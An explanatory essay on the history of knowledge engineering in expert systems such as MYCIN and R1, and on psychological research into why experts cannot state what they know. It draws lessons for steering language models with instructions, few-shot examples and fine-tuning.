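# What expert systems teach about steering language models with expert examples

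## What was knowledge engineering, and what does it mean to specify behavior by example?

An expert system is a computer program that applies expert knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to cases in a narrow field such as blood infections or mass spectrometry. Knowledge engineering is the work of eliciting that knowledge from experts, then encoding, testing and maintaining it in the program. Both peaked in the 1970s and 1980s. Organizations now face a similar job with language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of existing writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. An organization that wants a model to work as its best people do can write instructions for it. Often it supplies a small set of examples of expert work instead, on the theory that showing good work is easier than describing how to do it. Knowledge engineers spent about twenty years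 putting expert knowledge into explicit form, and they left unusually frank records of where that went wrong.

The word "expert" raised hopes that many expert systems could not meet. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took it to mean narrow specialization plus competence, and thought it more useful to ask how well a program does on a specific set of tasks than to argue about where expertise begins. They distinguished these programs from others because their knowledge is explicit and can serve more than one use. An ordinary payroll program embodies tax law, but it cannot work out how someone's tax would change with two more deductions unless a programmer recodes it. A knowledge-based payroll program could work this out without being recoded.

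### The parts of an expert system

The rule base is the full set of if-then rules, and working memory temporarily stores facts about the current case. The inference engine matches the rules against those facts. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give its basic cycle as recognize, resolve, act. The rule format is older than AI. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, trace it to the production systems that Emil Post proposed in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation.

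A rule from the 1974 version of MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, is short enough to step through. It appears in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN. In this example, the program's working memory holds five facts: the sample came from the blood; the organism is gram-negative, meaning it does not hold the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain; it is rod-shaped; it grows without oxygen; and the physician thinks it entered the body through the gut.

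In the recognize step, the engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule in the rule base. All five of this rule's conditions hold, so it joins the conflict set, the list of rules whose conditions the facts currently satisfy. In the resolve step, the engine picks a rule from the set by some fixed policy, such as preferring the rule with the most conditions. In the act step, it "fires" the rule by adding to working memory the conclusion that the organism is probably a bacteroides, a common gut bacterium, with a certainty of 0.9. The new fact may satisfy a rule about treatment that did not match before, so the engine repeats the cycle until no rule matches.

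MYCIN ran the process in the other direction. It started from a question (which organism is this?), looked for rules that could answer it, and then tried to establish their conditions, prompting the physician for any fact it could not derive. The parts are the same either way, and all the medical knowledge is in the rules rather than the engine. If four of the five facts are present and the fifth is unknown, this rule contributes nothing.

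Researchers began separating knowledge from engine because mixing the two was a practical nuisance. MYCIN's predecessor at Stanford, DENDRAL, inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the world's first expert system. *Knowledge Engineering* recounts that in DENDRAL's earliest version, the fact that carbon has an atomic weight of 12 was written into the program code, so adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the code. The team had only 64K of working memory, so they put in just the knowledge they thought the program would need, then kept discovering on new test cases that something was missing. Moving the facts into tables made additions trivial. With MYCIN the group went further, and could remove the medical rules and keep the rest as EMYCIN, an empty "shell" ready for rules from another field.

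### What a knowledge engineer did

The knowledge engineer filled the shell by putting the expert's knowledge into the form the program needed. The bacteroides rule shows the last and easiest stage of the job. The engineer typed a command for a new rule, entered four conditions and a conclusion in stilted English, and rated the certainty at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN translated the rule into its internal code, translated it back into English and printed the result for approval. The printed version had five conditions because "gram negative rod" contains two facts, the stain and the shape.

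Most of the labor came before and after the engineer typed in the rules. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the hardest stage was the first, when the engineer helped the expert lay out the field's concepts and their relations in a form a program could use. The engineer by definition knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably not the one that high performance requires. Once the two had a framework, the rule base grew quickly. The expert then told the engineer what to add or change, and the engineer made the change, reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. Next, the expert tried the system on new cases until it made a mistake. The two repeated this process until the system handled a substantial number of new cases without a problem.

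Buchanan and Shortliffe's group thought this loop was simple and effective, but so slow that they counted it among the key problems in building an expert system. They built tools to speed it up, including a library of test cases that ran overnight. They also had to give up the assumption that an expert could write each new rule without looking at the others. Some experts did better when they could see similar rules, mostly because they found it hard to give the strength of evidence a number, such as 0.9, and easier to rank one piece of evidence above another.

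### Feigenbaum's thesis and the boom

The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum launched the Stanford project behind these programs. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) drew on them to argue that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the strength or generality of its reasoning method. Early AI researchers had hoped instead to find general-purpose reasoning engines and feed them facts. MYCIN is decent evidence for Feigenbaum's view, because whatever competence it had came from its rules. As Bobrow and colleagues point out, it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment cures them, and most of its chains of reasoning were short.

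If the thesis is right, the hard part of building a competent program is acquiring the knowledge rather than designing the reasoning. The "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", a phrase usually associated with Feigenbaum, is the claim that getting knowledge out of experts limits the building of expert systems more than anything else. The abstract of the 1977 paper puts acquiring knowledge first among the technical issues, ahead of representing it and using it to construct lines of reasoning. The observation is older, though. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the bottleneck obvious from early experience with DENDRAL and cites a 1970 paper by Buchanan and colleagues for it.

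A commercial industry followed a few years later. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) quotes a contemporary account that dates the industry to 1981, when two companies spun off from Feigenbaum's Stanford project. By 1985 the main international AI conference drew more than 7,500 people, and a forecast from that year predicted that the expert systems market would grow about elevenfold by 1990. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts typical estimates of investment in 1985 at around a billion dollars a year. The showpiece was XCON, a program that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to equal a high-functioning professional, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

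The forecasts did not come true. Many of the new companies sold shells, which had the engine but not the rules. Senator reports that this was not a viable business because customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their field, and acquiring and representing that knowledge was the major cost. This is roughly what Feigenbaum's thesis would predict. The technology did not fail everywhere, though. Gaines cites a system at an Eli Lilly fermentation plant that the resident expert's colleagues called "Phil in a box". It reliably reached the same conclusions as the expert and freed 40 hours a month of his time.

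### Telling a language model what to do

The modern version of the job starts with an existing model. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to draft replies to complaints the way its most experienced complaints handler would. The insurer can approach this in three ways, and many organizations combine them.

One way to steer a language model is to give it written instructions, such as "state the decision in the first sentence," "apologize once," and "never speculate about fault." These go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, and they need no examples. They are the closest equivalent to a rule base, but no engine checks conditions one by one, and the model's response depends on how it interprets the wording.

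The insurer can also put some past complaints into the prompt, each with the handler's reply. Each pair is a demonstration, a recorded case together with what the expert did or wrote in it. Placing a few demonstrations in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. "A few" usually means between two or three and a few dozen. Models that accept very long prompts can take hundreds, though "few-shot" no longer fits well then. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model itself, so the demonstrations stop having an effect once the insurer removes them from the prompt.

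In fine-tuning, the insurer instead changes the model by training it further on the demonstrations, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The result is a new version of the model that needs no examples in the prompt. A small set for fine-tuning is larger than a small set for prompting. It ranges very roughly from fifty or a hundred demonstrations to one or two thousand, while large training efforts use tens of thousands or more. How much a given number of demonstrations achieves depends on the task and the model, so these figures are not thresholds.

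The rules and the demonstrations each number a few hundred, but a rule contains different information from a demonstration. The bacteroides rule lists only the five facts that matter. A demonstration of the same case would be a patient's file and the physician's diagnosis. The file would also contain the patient's age, the ward, the date and much else, and nothing in it would mark the five facts that led to the diagnosis. Whatever learns from the file, rather than the expert, would have to pick them out.

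Specifying behavior with so few examples is conceivable because a language model starts with knowledge, whereas an expert system started empty. EMYCIN could not diagnose anything without rules. *Knowledge Engineering* distinguishes the expertise that engineers sought from general knowledge of the field and common sense about the world, and notes that an expert system needs some of the latter two as well. Engineers had to enter all of it by hand, but a language model already has a great deal of general knowledge and common sense. Senator describes large models as another method of capturing knowledge, one that learns from the natural language on the internet. The resulting knowledge is extensive and easy to access, but it is uncurated, some of it may be wrong, and people can hardly examine it in the weights. A model's prior is the set of expectations it has before it sees any of the insurer's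 examples. The insurer's model can already write a courteous letter without them, but it lacks this insurer's way of deciding and replying, and its prior may contain another company's way instead.

### The three problems

Knowledge engineers ran into three problems that also matter for people collecting examples today. One was that experts could not say what they knew. In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) explain that the conventional approach assumed that the knowledge existed and that a project could find an expert who had it and could articulate it to a knowledge engineer. Whether demonstrations remove the need for someone to articulate the knowledge is an open question. The complaints handler only has to keep answering complaints, but somebody must still choose which replies to use and judge whether the model's drafts are good. That person may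 be no better at explaining their choices than the experts of 1982 were at explaining theirs.

Rule bases also failed to cover some kinds of case. Bobrow and colleagues observed that a typical expert system often did not state the limits of its knowledge, and Senator lists unreliable results at or beyond those limits among the failings that turned people against the technology. Sets of examples have gaps too. Thirty letters about late payments and refused claims do not settle how to answer a customer's widow who complains about a policy that the insurer sold in another country. An expert system might have had no rule that matched her complaint, but a language model will very likely write a reply anyway, based on its prior. That reply may read as well as the others, so people may not notice that the examples didn't cover the case.

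Companies that had bought software to automate expertise found that they also had to hire new experts to maintain it, according to Communications of the ACM. If the insurer had changed a policy, a knowledge engineer would have had to find the rules that encoded the old one. With demonstrations, the old policy is spread across every letter the handler wrote while it was in force, including letters that the insurer chose for their tone but that happen to contain an outdated deadline or refund limit.

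## Why could experts not say what they knew?

Knowledge engineers often found that experts gave poor accounts of how they did their work. There are at least four explanations. The expert's skill may have become automatic, so that she no longer notices the steps. She may give reasons that sound right but had little to do with her decision. She may know something that she remembers only when a particular case requires it. Or the knowledge may lie in how a group works together, so that no single member could state all of it. A single interview can suffer from all of these problems, but they need different remedies. Asking about a recent case can remind an expert of an exception she forgot, but it won't recover a step she never noticed taking.

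### Skill that has become automatic

Explanations usually start with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell." In one of his examples, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say which features they went by. Polanyi thought this was because they attend to the whole face and only rely on the features, much as a pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music. If she starts watching her fingers, she may stumble. Tacit knowledge is this kind of knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

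Polanyi also doubted that a rule could replace tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and for a given lean, the radius of the curve she needs grows with the square of her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and telling it to a beginner wouldn't keep her upright. This is a good argument against teaching cycling by formula, but a weaker one against expert systems, because a machine may be able to use a formula that a person can't. The engineer still can't get the formula from the expert, so someone has to find it another way.

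The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed an explanation for how skills become hard to report. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in a short-term memory of perhaps four items, and whatever they have since stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. Someone who multiplies 45 by 17 in her head can report the intermediate result 315, because she had to hold it in short-term memory, but someone who adds 3 and 4 can report only the 7. Practice turns tasks of the first kind into tasks of the second. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program. The process typically becomes about ten times faster, but its intermediate results no longer reach short-term memory. A novice may therefore be able to describe a step that an expert can't. This was a problem for knowledge engineers, who looked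 for the most experienced person they could find.

Researchers on surgical training have tried to measure how much experts leave out when they describe a procedure. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Richard Clark of the University of Southern California and colleagues interviewed ten trauma surgeons separately about how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. They compared three methods: unaided recall, recall during a simulation of the procedure, and cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that probes for the decisions and cues behind each step. The structured interview gave descriptions about 70% more complete and accurate than either kind of recall. (If recall had produced 50 steps out of 100, a structured interview that did 70% better would produce 85.) Simulating the procedure was apparently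 not enough by itself to help the surgeons recall the missing steps.

Surgical educators often estimate that surgeons leave out half or more of the steps and decision points when they explain a procedure. Researchers get such figures by checking each surgeon's account against a list meant to be complete. That list usually comes from structured interviews with other surgeons, so the comparison favors structured interviews. The list will also lack any step that all of those surgeons have stopped noticing, so the true share left out could be larger.

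### Reasons that people make up afterwards

A fluent but wrong explanation is harder to detect than a missing step, which may leave a visible gap. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often give such explanations without realizing it. When asked why they did something, people judge what would plausibly cause someone to do it and report that, instead of recalling the process that led them to do it.

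In one experiment, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Some of the word pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, as "ocean-moon" was for Tide. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

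Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the people in these studies may have understood their own behavior better than it appears. The shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and not wanted to look silly. The word pairs may have been only part of the cause, in which case a student who credited her mother's detergent was partly right. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gives better evidence of where such reports come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis center. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would soon meet. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because each fact applied for some readers and not others,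 the experimenters could calculate its real effect. They also asked observers who had not seen the file to guess what effect such facts would have.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

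The readers were right about which facts had shaped their judgments of intelligence, but mostly wrong about their other judgments. In both cases their answers closely matched those of people who had read nothing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theory, which is correct about what makes someone seem intelligent and wrong about what makes her likable. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics who reanalyzed the experiment concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

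None of these people were experts, and under the theory, experts should sometimes do better. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports wherever a profession, such as college admissions or car repair, teaches explicit rules for a judgment and gives feedback on whether people follow them. They attributed this accuracy to knowing the rules rather than to insight. The mechanic remembers how one is supposed to tell ignition trouble from carburetor trouble, and his practice happens to match.

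The expert's account may be most reliable where the engineer could have looked the answer up. This is a problem if the engineer wants to capture what the expert adds to the textbook. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the field's methods, similarly criticized engineers for tending to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems.

### The weights that decisions imply

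Researchers can check an expert's explanation against her decisions. They ask her to judge many cases that differ on known factors, work out statistically how much each factor affects her judgments, and compare the result with how much she says each factor matters.

Suppose a stockbroker rates four otherwise identical stocks out of 10. A stock with rising earnings and heavy trading gets 8, one with rising earnings and light trading gets 5, one with falling earnings and heavy trading gets 4, and one with falling earnings and light trading gets 3. On average, rising earnings add 3 points (6.5 against 3.5) and heavy trading adds 2 (6 against 4). If the broker says she weighs the two factors equally, her stated split is 50–50, but the split in her ratings is 60–40. With more factors and less tidy cases, researchers usually fit an equation in which the rating is a sum of the factors, each multiplied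 by a weight, and compare those weights with the ones the expert states.

No pair of weights can fully express the four ratings, because heavy trading adds 3 points when earnings are rising but only 1 when they are falling. Psychologists call it configural use of information when the effect of one factor depends on another. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors from Standard & Poor's reports, and found substantial configural use in both brokers' ratings. An if-then rule can express such a dependence, but someone has to know about it to write the rule. A broker's decisions reflect the dependence even if she is unaware of it, which is one reason some researchers wanted programs to learn from decisions rather than from stated rules.

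A few years later, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman proposed using the approach to describe how investment professionals use information. Because their sample and cases were limited, they told readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method rather than a finished investigation. A 1971 review by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, mostly of studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, is better evidence on the size of the gap. They found serious discrepancies between stated and implied weights in every study that allowed the comparison.

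Nisbett and Wilson also noted in their review that almost all the studies found some agreement between experts' stated and actual weights. They suspected that the experts were reciting their training, and suggested testing this by asking a broker what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts her own decisions as well as her account of herself does, her account does not come from self-knowledge. This seems like the right test, and a knowledge engineer could use it too.

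When the broker's stated weights differ from the weights implied by her decisions, the implied weights may be wrong. If high earnings and heavy trading nearly always occur together in the cases, no statistical method can show which of them she relied on. Even good implied weights describe the pattern of her decisions, not the thinking that produced it.

### Ericsson and Simon's defense of verbal reports

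Ericsson and Simon thought that psychologists had drawn too sweeping a lesson from such work. They replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the inaccurate reports came from bad questions. In many of the experiments, people could answer without consulting memory at all. For example, a man who is told that he accepted stronger electric shocks than most people, and is then asked why, can easily answer with a guess. Often the questions came too long after the event. And some questions concerned things that had never been in anyone's mind, such as why a participant had behaved differently from a group she had never met.

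Reports that people give while they work, or immediately afterwards, are much more accurate. Ericsson and Simon cited an experiment in which people sorted cards and stated the rule they were using on each trial. The original researchers had concluded that the stated rules did not match people's actions. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated and reanalyzed the experiment, people put the card where their stated rule required on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The result is unusually clear for psychology, but sorting cards by a conscious rule is very different from recognizing a face.

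Nisbett and Wilson interpreted one experiment differently from Ericsson and Simon. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint beforehand, and they all credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson thought this cast doubt even on the correct reports. Ericsson and Simon drew attention to the often overlooked fact that everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who didn't remember it had reached the solution in a single step. They argued that the people who solved it in one step had nothing in memory to report.

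How the engineer asks also matters, because some questions change how the expert works. Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud, in which a person voices whatever is already on her mind, from explaining, in which she has to give reasons she might not otherwise have thought about. They expected thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing their thought process. Explaining is more likely to change it. In one study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments as they went took two or three times as long, and there were signs that they weighted the evidence differently from before. An engineer who keeps interrupting to ask "why?" may get a justification, but the recorded procedure may be slower than the expert's usual one and differ from it in other ways.

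Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon less than it seems. They accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon wanted to use. Both pairs also agreed that people cannot report how they recognize something. For expert work, this agreement may matter more than the dispute, because rapid recognition is a large part of what distinguishes an expert. When chess grandmasters think aloud, for example, they often do not mention the information that leads them straight to a move. Ericsson and Simon quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice that a think-aloud record is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

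### Knowledge that needs a case to bring it out

Experts leave out some things they remember and could report because the question doesn't bring them to mind. Ericsson and Simon thought that general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" were especially poor. To answer one, a person has to recall several occasions and generalize from them, or else describe how the task ought to be done. They contrasted such questions with the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. Interviewers using it ask about one particular occasion, so the person doesn't have to generalize. For example, they asked pilots back from combat to think of a time when they had felt acute disorientation or strong vertigo, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

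This fits what knowledge engineers saw at Stanford, where the DENDRAL team kept finding through new test cases that something was missing. The chemists knew the missing chemistry, but nobody had yet asked a question that needed it.

Tom Gruber built a program around this idea in his doctoral research, which he published as a book in 1989. According to *Knowledge Acquisition*, an account on his website, the program watched an expert carry out a task and then asked for a justification of each decision. In one experiment, it interviewed a cardiac surgeon about a patient with signs of heart disease to learn the surgeon's strategy for ordering tests and treatments. The program needed a good deal of built-in knowledge about diagnosis to give the surgeon a usable way to work through the case.

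This is the most hopeful of the four explanations for the engineer, because the right prompt brings out the knowledge. But somebody has to think of that prompt, and the person choosing the cases usually knows less about the subject than the expert does.

### How engineers tried to get the knowledge out

The simplest method was the interview. In an unstructured interview, the engineer asks the expert to talk about the job and follows up on whatever seems interesting. In a structured interview, the engineer works through prepared questions, often drawn from manuals or an early version of the rule base. Both are good for learning a field's vocabulary. But the expert is more likely than with other methods to make up tidy reasons after the fact, because she isn't working on an actual case.

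In a thinking-aloud session, the engineer gives the expert a real case, asks her to say whatever comes to mind as she works on it, and analyzes the recording later. This keeps her account close to how she actually works. But the analysis is laborious, and experts tend to stop talking during the hard parts, which the engineer most wants to hear about.

Other methods avoid asking for explanations. In card sorting, the expert gets cards that each name a case or a concept, and puts the ones that belong together into piles. She then says what distinguishes the piles, and re-sorts the cards by other criteria until she can't think of any more. This can expose categories that she uses every day but would not think to mention.

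The repertory grid, from the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s, takes the same idea further. An engineer who wanted to understand how an insurer's best complaints handler thinks would show her three past complaints and ask how two of them are alike but different from the third. She might say that two of the customers want money and the other wants an apology. The engineer turns that distinction into a scale from 1 to 5, has her rate every complaint on it, and repeats the exercise with other sets of three. This produces a table with complaints along one side and distinctions along the other. If two complaints have nearly identical ratings but she handled them differently, the table lacks a distinction that she uses, and the engineer can ask her about that pair. The procedure is mechanical enough that by the mid-1980s John Boose had written a program that conducted it directly with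 the expert.

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method from Flanagan's technique in the 1980s, through work with firefighters. The expert chooses a difficult incident she experienced and recounts it. The interviewer then goes back over it several times, first to establish the order of events, then to find the points where she could have acted differently, and finally to ask what she noticed at each point and what a less experienced person might have missed. Using a real case helps prompt her memory, but the method still relies on recall, sometimes years after the incident, so it is open to Ericsson and Simon's objection about delay.

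Few people compared the methods systematically. The psychologist Robert Hoffman made an early attempt in 1987, counting how many informative statements each method produced per minute of total effort, including preparation and analysis. Unstructured interviews produced fewer than giving experts constrained versions of familiar tasks or studying how they handled tough cases. This measure is useful for planning a project, but it counts trivial and critical facts equally. *First generation expert systems* concluded that no method was best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the field, the task, the expert and the engineer. It also found that people who built expert systems had documented their methods poorly, which limited what others could learn from their experience.

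### Was the expert really the problem?

All of these methods assume that one expert has the knowledge, but some of it may be spread across several people. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none succeeded from published articles alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, and those people didn't always know which details of their own practice made it work. A milder version of this happens in offices, where a complaints handler may write excellent letters partly because a colleague in the claims department warns her about the awkward files. She might not mention the warnings in an interview because they don't feel like something she knows.

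The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that knowledge engineers were badly placed to see this. She spent years observing artificial intelligence laboratories from the inside, and argued in a 1993 article, *Engineering Knowledge*, that the engineers' own idea of knowledge caused much of their trouble. They treated knowledge as something explicit in an individual's head that an interviewer could extract. So they talked to one expert, often away from the workplace, instead of watching several people work. When the result disappointed them, they tended to blame the expert for being inarticulate. Forsythe noticed that the engineers described their own work just as narrowly. They counted programming but left out much of the talking, meeting and looking after equipment that filled their days.

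The surgical research gives her some support. If an interviewer can get a much fuller description from the same kind of expert by asking differently, then part of what was missing was due to how experts were asked. But automatic skill is still a problem. A surgeon who no longer notices a step won't mention it to an anthropologist either. The anthropologist is more likely to see the surgeon do it if the step is a hand movement, but there may be nothing to observe if it is a judgment about what the surgeon sees.

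Cullen and Bryman raised a different doubt in 1988. They surveyed expert system projects and questioned whether the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" was really developers' main obstacle. The claim had come largely from research projects such as DENDRAL and MYCIN, which took on hard scientific and medical problems, and it might not hold for ordinary commercial systems. Findings from working projects, in turn, might not hold for harder problems, because managers who had heard about the bottleneck had good reason to choose narrow tasks with written procedures and avoid those that depended on an expert's judgment. A company encoding its own pension rules could get most of what it needed from the rulebook and might well have found acquisition easy, but it would have learned little about how hard it is to capture what an experienced physician notices when a patient walks in.

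## Why did rule bases fail on cases nobody had foreseen?

XCON, the program that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, began as a Carnegie Mellon University project called R1. John McDermott, who developed it, described in detail what his first rules lacked and how he found out. Digital let customers combine hundreds of components as they liked, so most of the computers it sold were unique. For each order, someone had to add any part the customer had forgotten and work out where about 90 components would go. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs but failed each time.

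### Building R1

In December 1978, McDermott spent several days with Dick Caruso, an engineer who had already divided the job of configuring computer orders into subtasks, and went home with two configuration manuals. According to *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981), by April he had about 250 rules, which could configure simple orders for one model, the VAX-11/780, but went wrong on complex ones. From the number and kinds of mistakes, he guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed.

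McDermott had tried to get the exceptions in advance. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a technical report on the program, describes how he would name a subtask, ask experts what they might do in it, and then press them for the circumstances in which that would be wrong. This suited the experts, who described their work roughly as "do y, unless z." They usually assured him that he had everything. But when the program began to process orders, experts looked at the output and asked how it could have done that. The conditions it lacked were mostly ordinary ones that seemed obvious once someone mentioned them.

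McDermott suspected that the way people who configure computers store their knowledge makes it hard for them to get from an action to its conditions. If he asked when it would be wrong to put a power supply in a cabinet, the expert had only the action to go on. With a diagram of a badly configured computer, the expert could see the whole situation and object. This is his guess from one project, but it fits what the DENDRAL team saw with its test cases, and it worked well enough for him to build the rest of R1 on it.

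From May to September 1979, McDermott ran orders through R1 and showed experts the results. When an expert objected, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked what the expert would have done instead, and how they would have known to do it. Then he copied the rule and added the missing condition to the copy. If the condition depended on information that R1 didn't have, he also wrote rules to collect it. One objection often led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations.

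Two of R1's rules for power supplies show how a general rule and its exception work together. The general rule says that if a module is in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a power supply is available, R1 should put the power supply in that space. The narrower rule has two more conditions. The module must be a unibus adaptor, which connects peripheral devices, and a particular voltage regulator must be available. R1 then adds both the power supply and the regulator. When all these conditions are met, both rules apply, and R1 selects the narrower one because it matches more facts.

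By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The ratio depends on which rules one counts. His 1980 report lists 772 rules, but only 480 of them contained knowledge about configuring computers. The rest did things like counting parts and printing diagrams. The 480 configuration rules had grown from fewer than 200, so the additions outnumbered the original rules on either count.

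### Every order was unusual in some way

A rule base without exceptions would still be useful if most orders had none. McDermott found that about 27% of the configuration rules fired on all 20 sample orders and 35% fired on none. The rest were spread fairly evenly between these extremes. He expected that very few rules would remain unused after 200 orders.

An average order used 41% of the configuration rules, or just under 200. All 20 orders used about 130 of these rules, but the other 65 or so were not needed for every order. Even the least demanding orders needed about 35 such rules. So although most exceptions were rare, every order involved some of them, and a program with only the rules that all the orders used would probably have got all 20 wrong.

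### The validation and what came after

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output ten orders at a time. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts were very impressed, and Digital decided to use R1 in place of human configurers.

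R1 made twelve mistakes in 50 validation orders. McDermott and an engineer at Digital corrected the program after each batch, so the later orders tested a better version and the total is not quite an error rate. McDermott reported in 1980 that R1 had processed more than 300 orders in its early months of use after the validation, with only nine unacceptable configurations. But between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, when people had expected R1 to get at least 90% right.

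These reports had five causes in roughly equal shares: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, bad input, and confusion on the part of the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules would therefore account for problems with about one order in six, which is still far worse than nine in 300. By then, R1 had spread to all of Digital's American assembly plants, and the average order had become more complex. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the validation. A sample of 50 recent orders would miss any exception that did not come up in those orders.

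One complaint was about something R1 did correctly. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part, and R1 added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. In July 1980 a plant manager explained that this made the output useless for assembly, because a plant that received an incomplete order built what it could and asked the customer about the rest. Nobody had told McDermott this, and checking against the configuration manuals would not have revealed it.

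McDermott worried that Digital did not understand that R1 would always make mistakes. He wrote that finished programs have no bugs by definition, but "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." Adding rules for new cases also took work, and maintaining XCON, as Digital called R1, later became a large job.

### The cholera patient

R1's mistakes usually concerned details of its own subject. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was more concerned about things that no specialist would think to mention. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), he called expert systems "brittle," meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't detect their own limits.

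His example was MYCIN. If a user tells it that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but any doctor would know to treat the severe diarrhea too, because without treatment the patient would most likely die from it long before the two weeks were over.

MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not for illness or death, and it could not predict a treatment's outcome. McCarthy pointed out that to predict the danger in cholera, a program would have to represent two processes at once, the antibiotic killing the bacteria and the damaged intestine losing fluid. He considered this a major unsolved problem for the whole field.

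MYCIN was built for blood infections and meningitis, so cholera is an unfair test, but nothing in the program stopped it from answering. McCarthy acknowledged that MYCIN did as well as specialists when people used it as intended, and that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. When asked after the lecture whether MYCIN needed common sense too, he said the answer wasn't clear. Some experts he consulted about selling it to doctors thought it would be fine if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it unusable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

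### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

MYCIN handled another unforeseen case much better. Scientists identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished. According to McCarthy, MYCIN replies "unrecognized response" when a user enters a bacterium that isn't in its knowledge base. This doesn't help the patient, but the doctor knows to look elsewhere. MYCIN's prescription for the cholera patient looks like any other, so the doctor gets no such warning.

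When no rule fires, the user can see that the program has no answer, but a rule that fires wrongly produces output with no sign of the mistake, so only someone who already knows the right answer will notice it. R1 was especially prone to these hidden mistakes because of how it handled exceptions. If McDermott had never learned about the voltage regulator, the general rule would still have matched, since a unibus adaptor is a module like any other. R1 would then have added only the power supply and printed its usual diagram. This is why the validation took six experts and about an hour per order.

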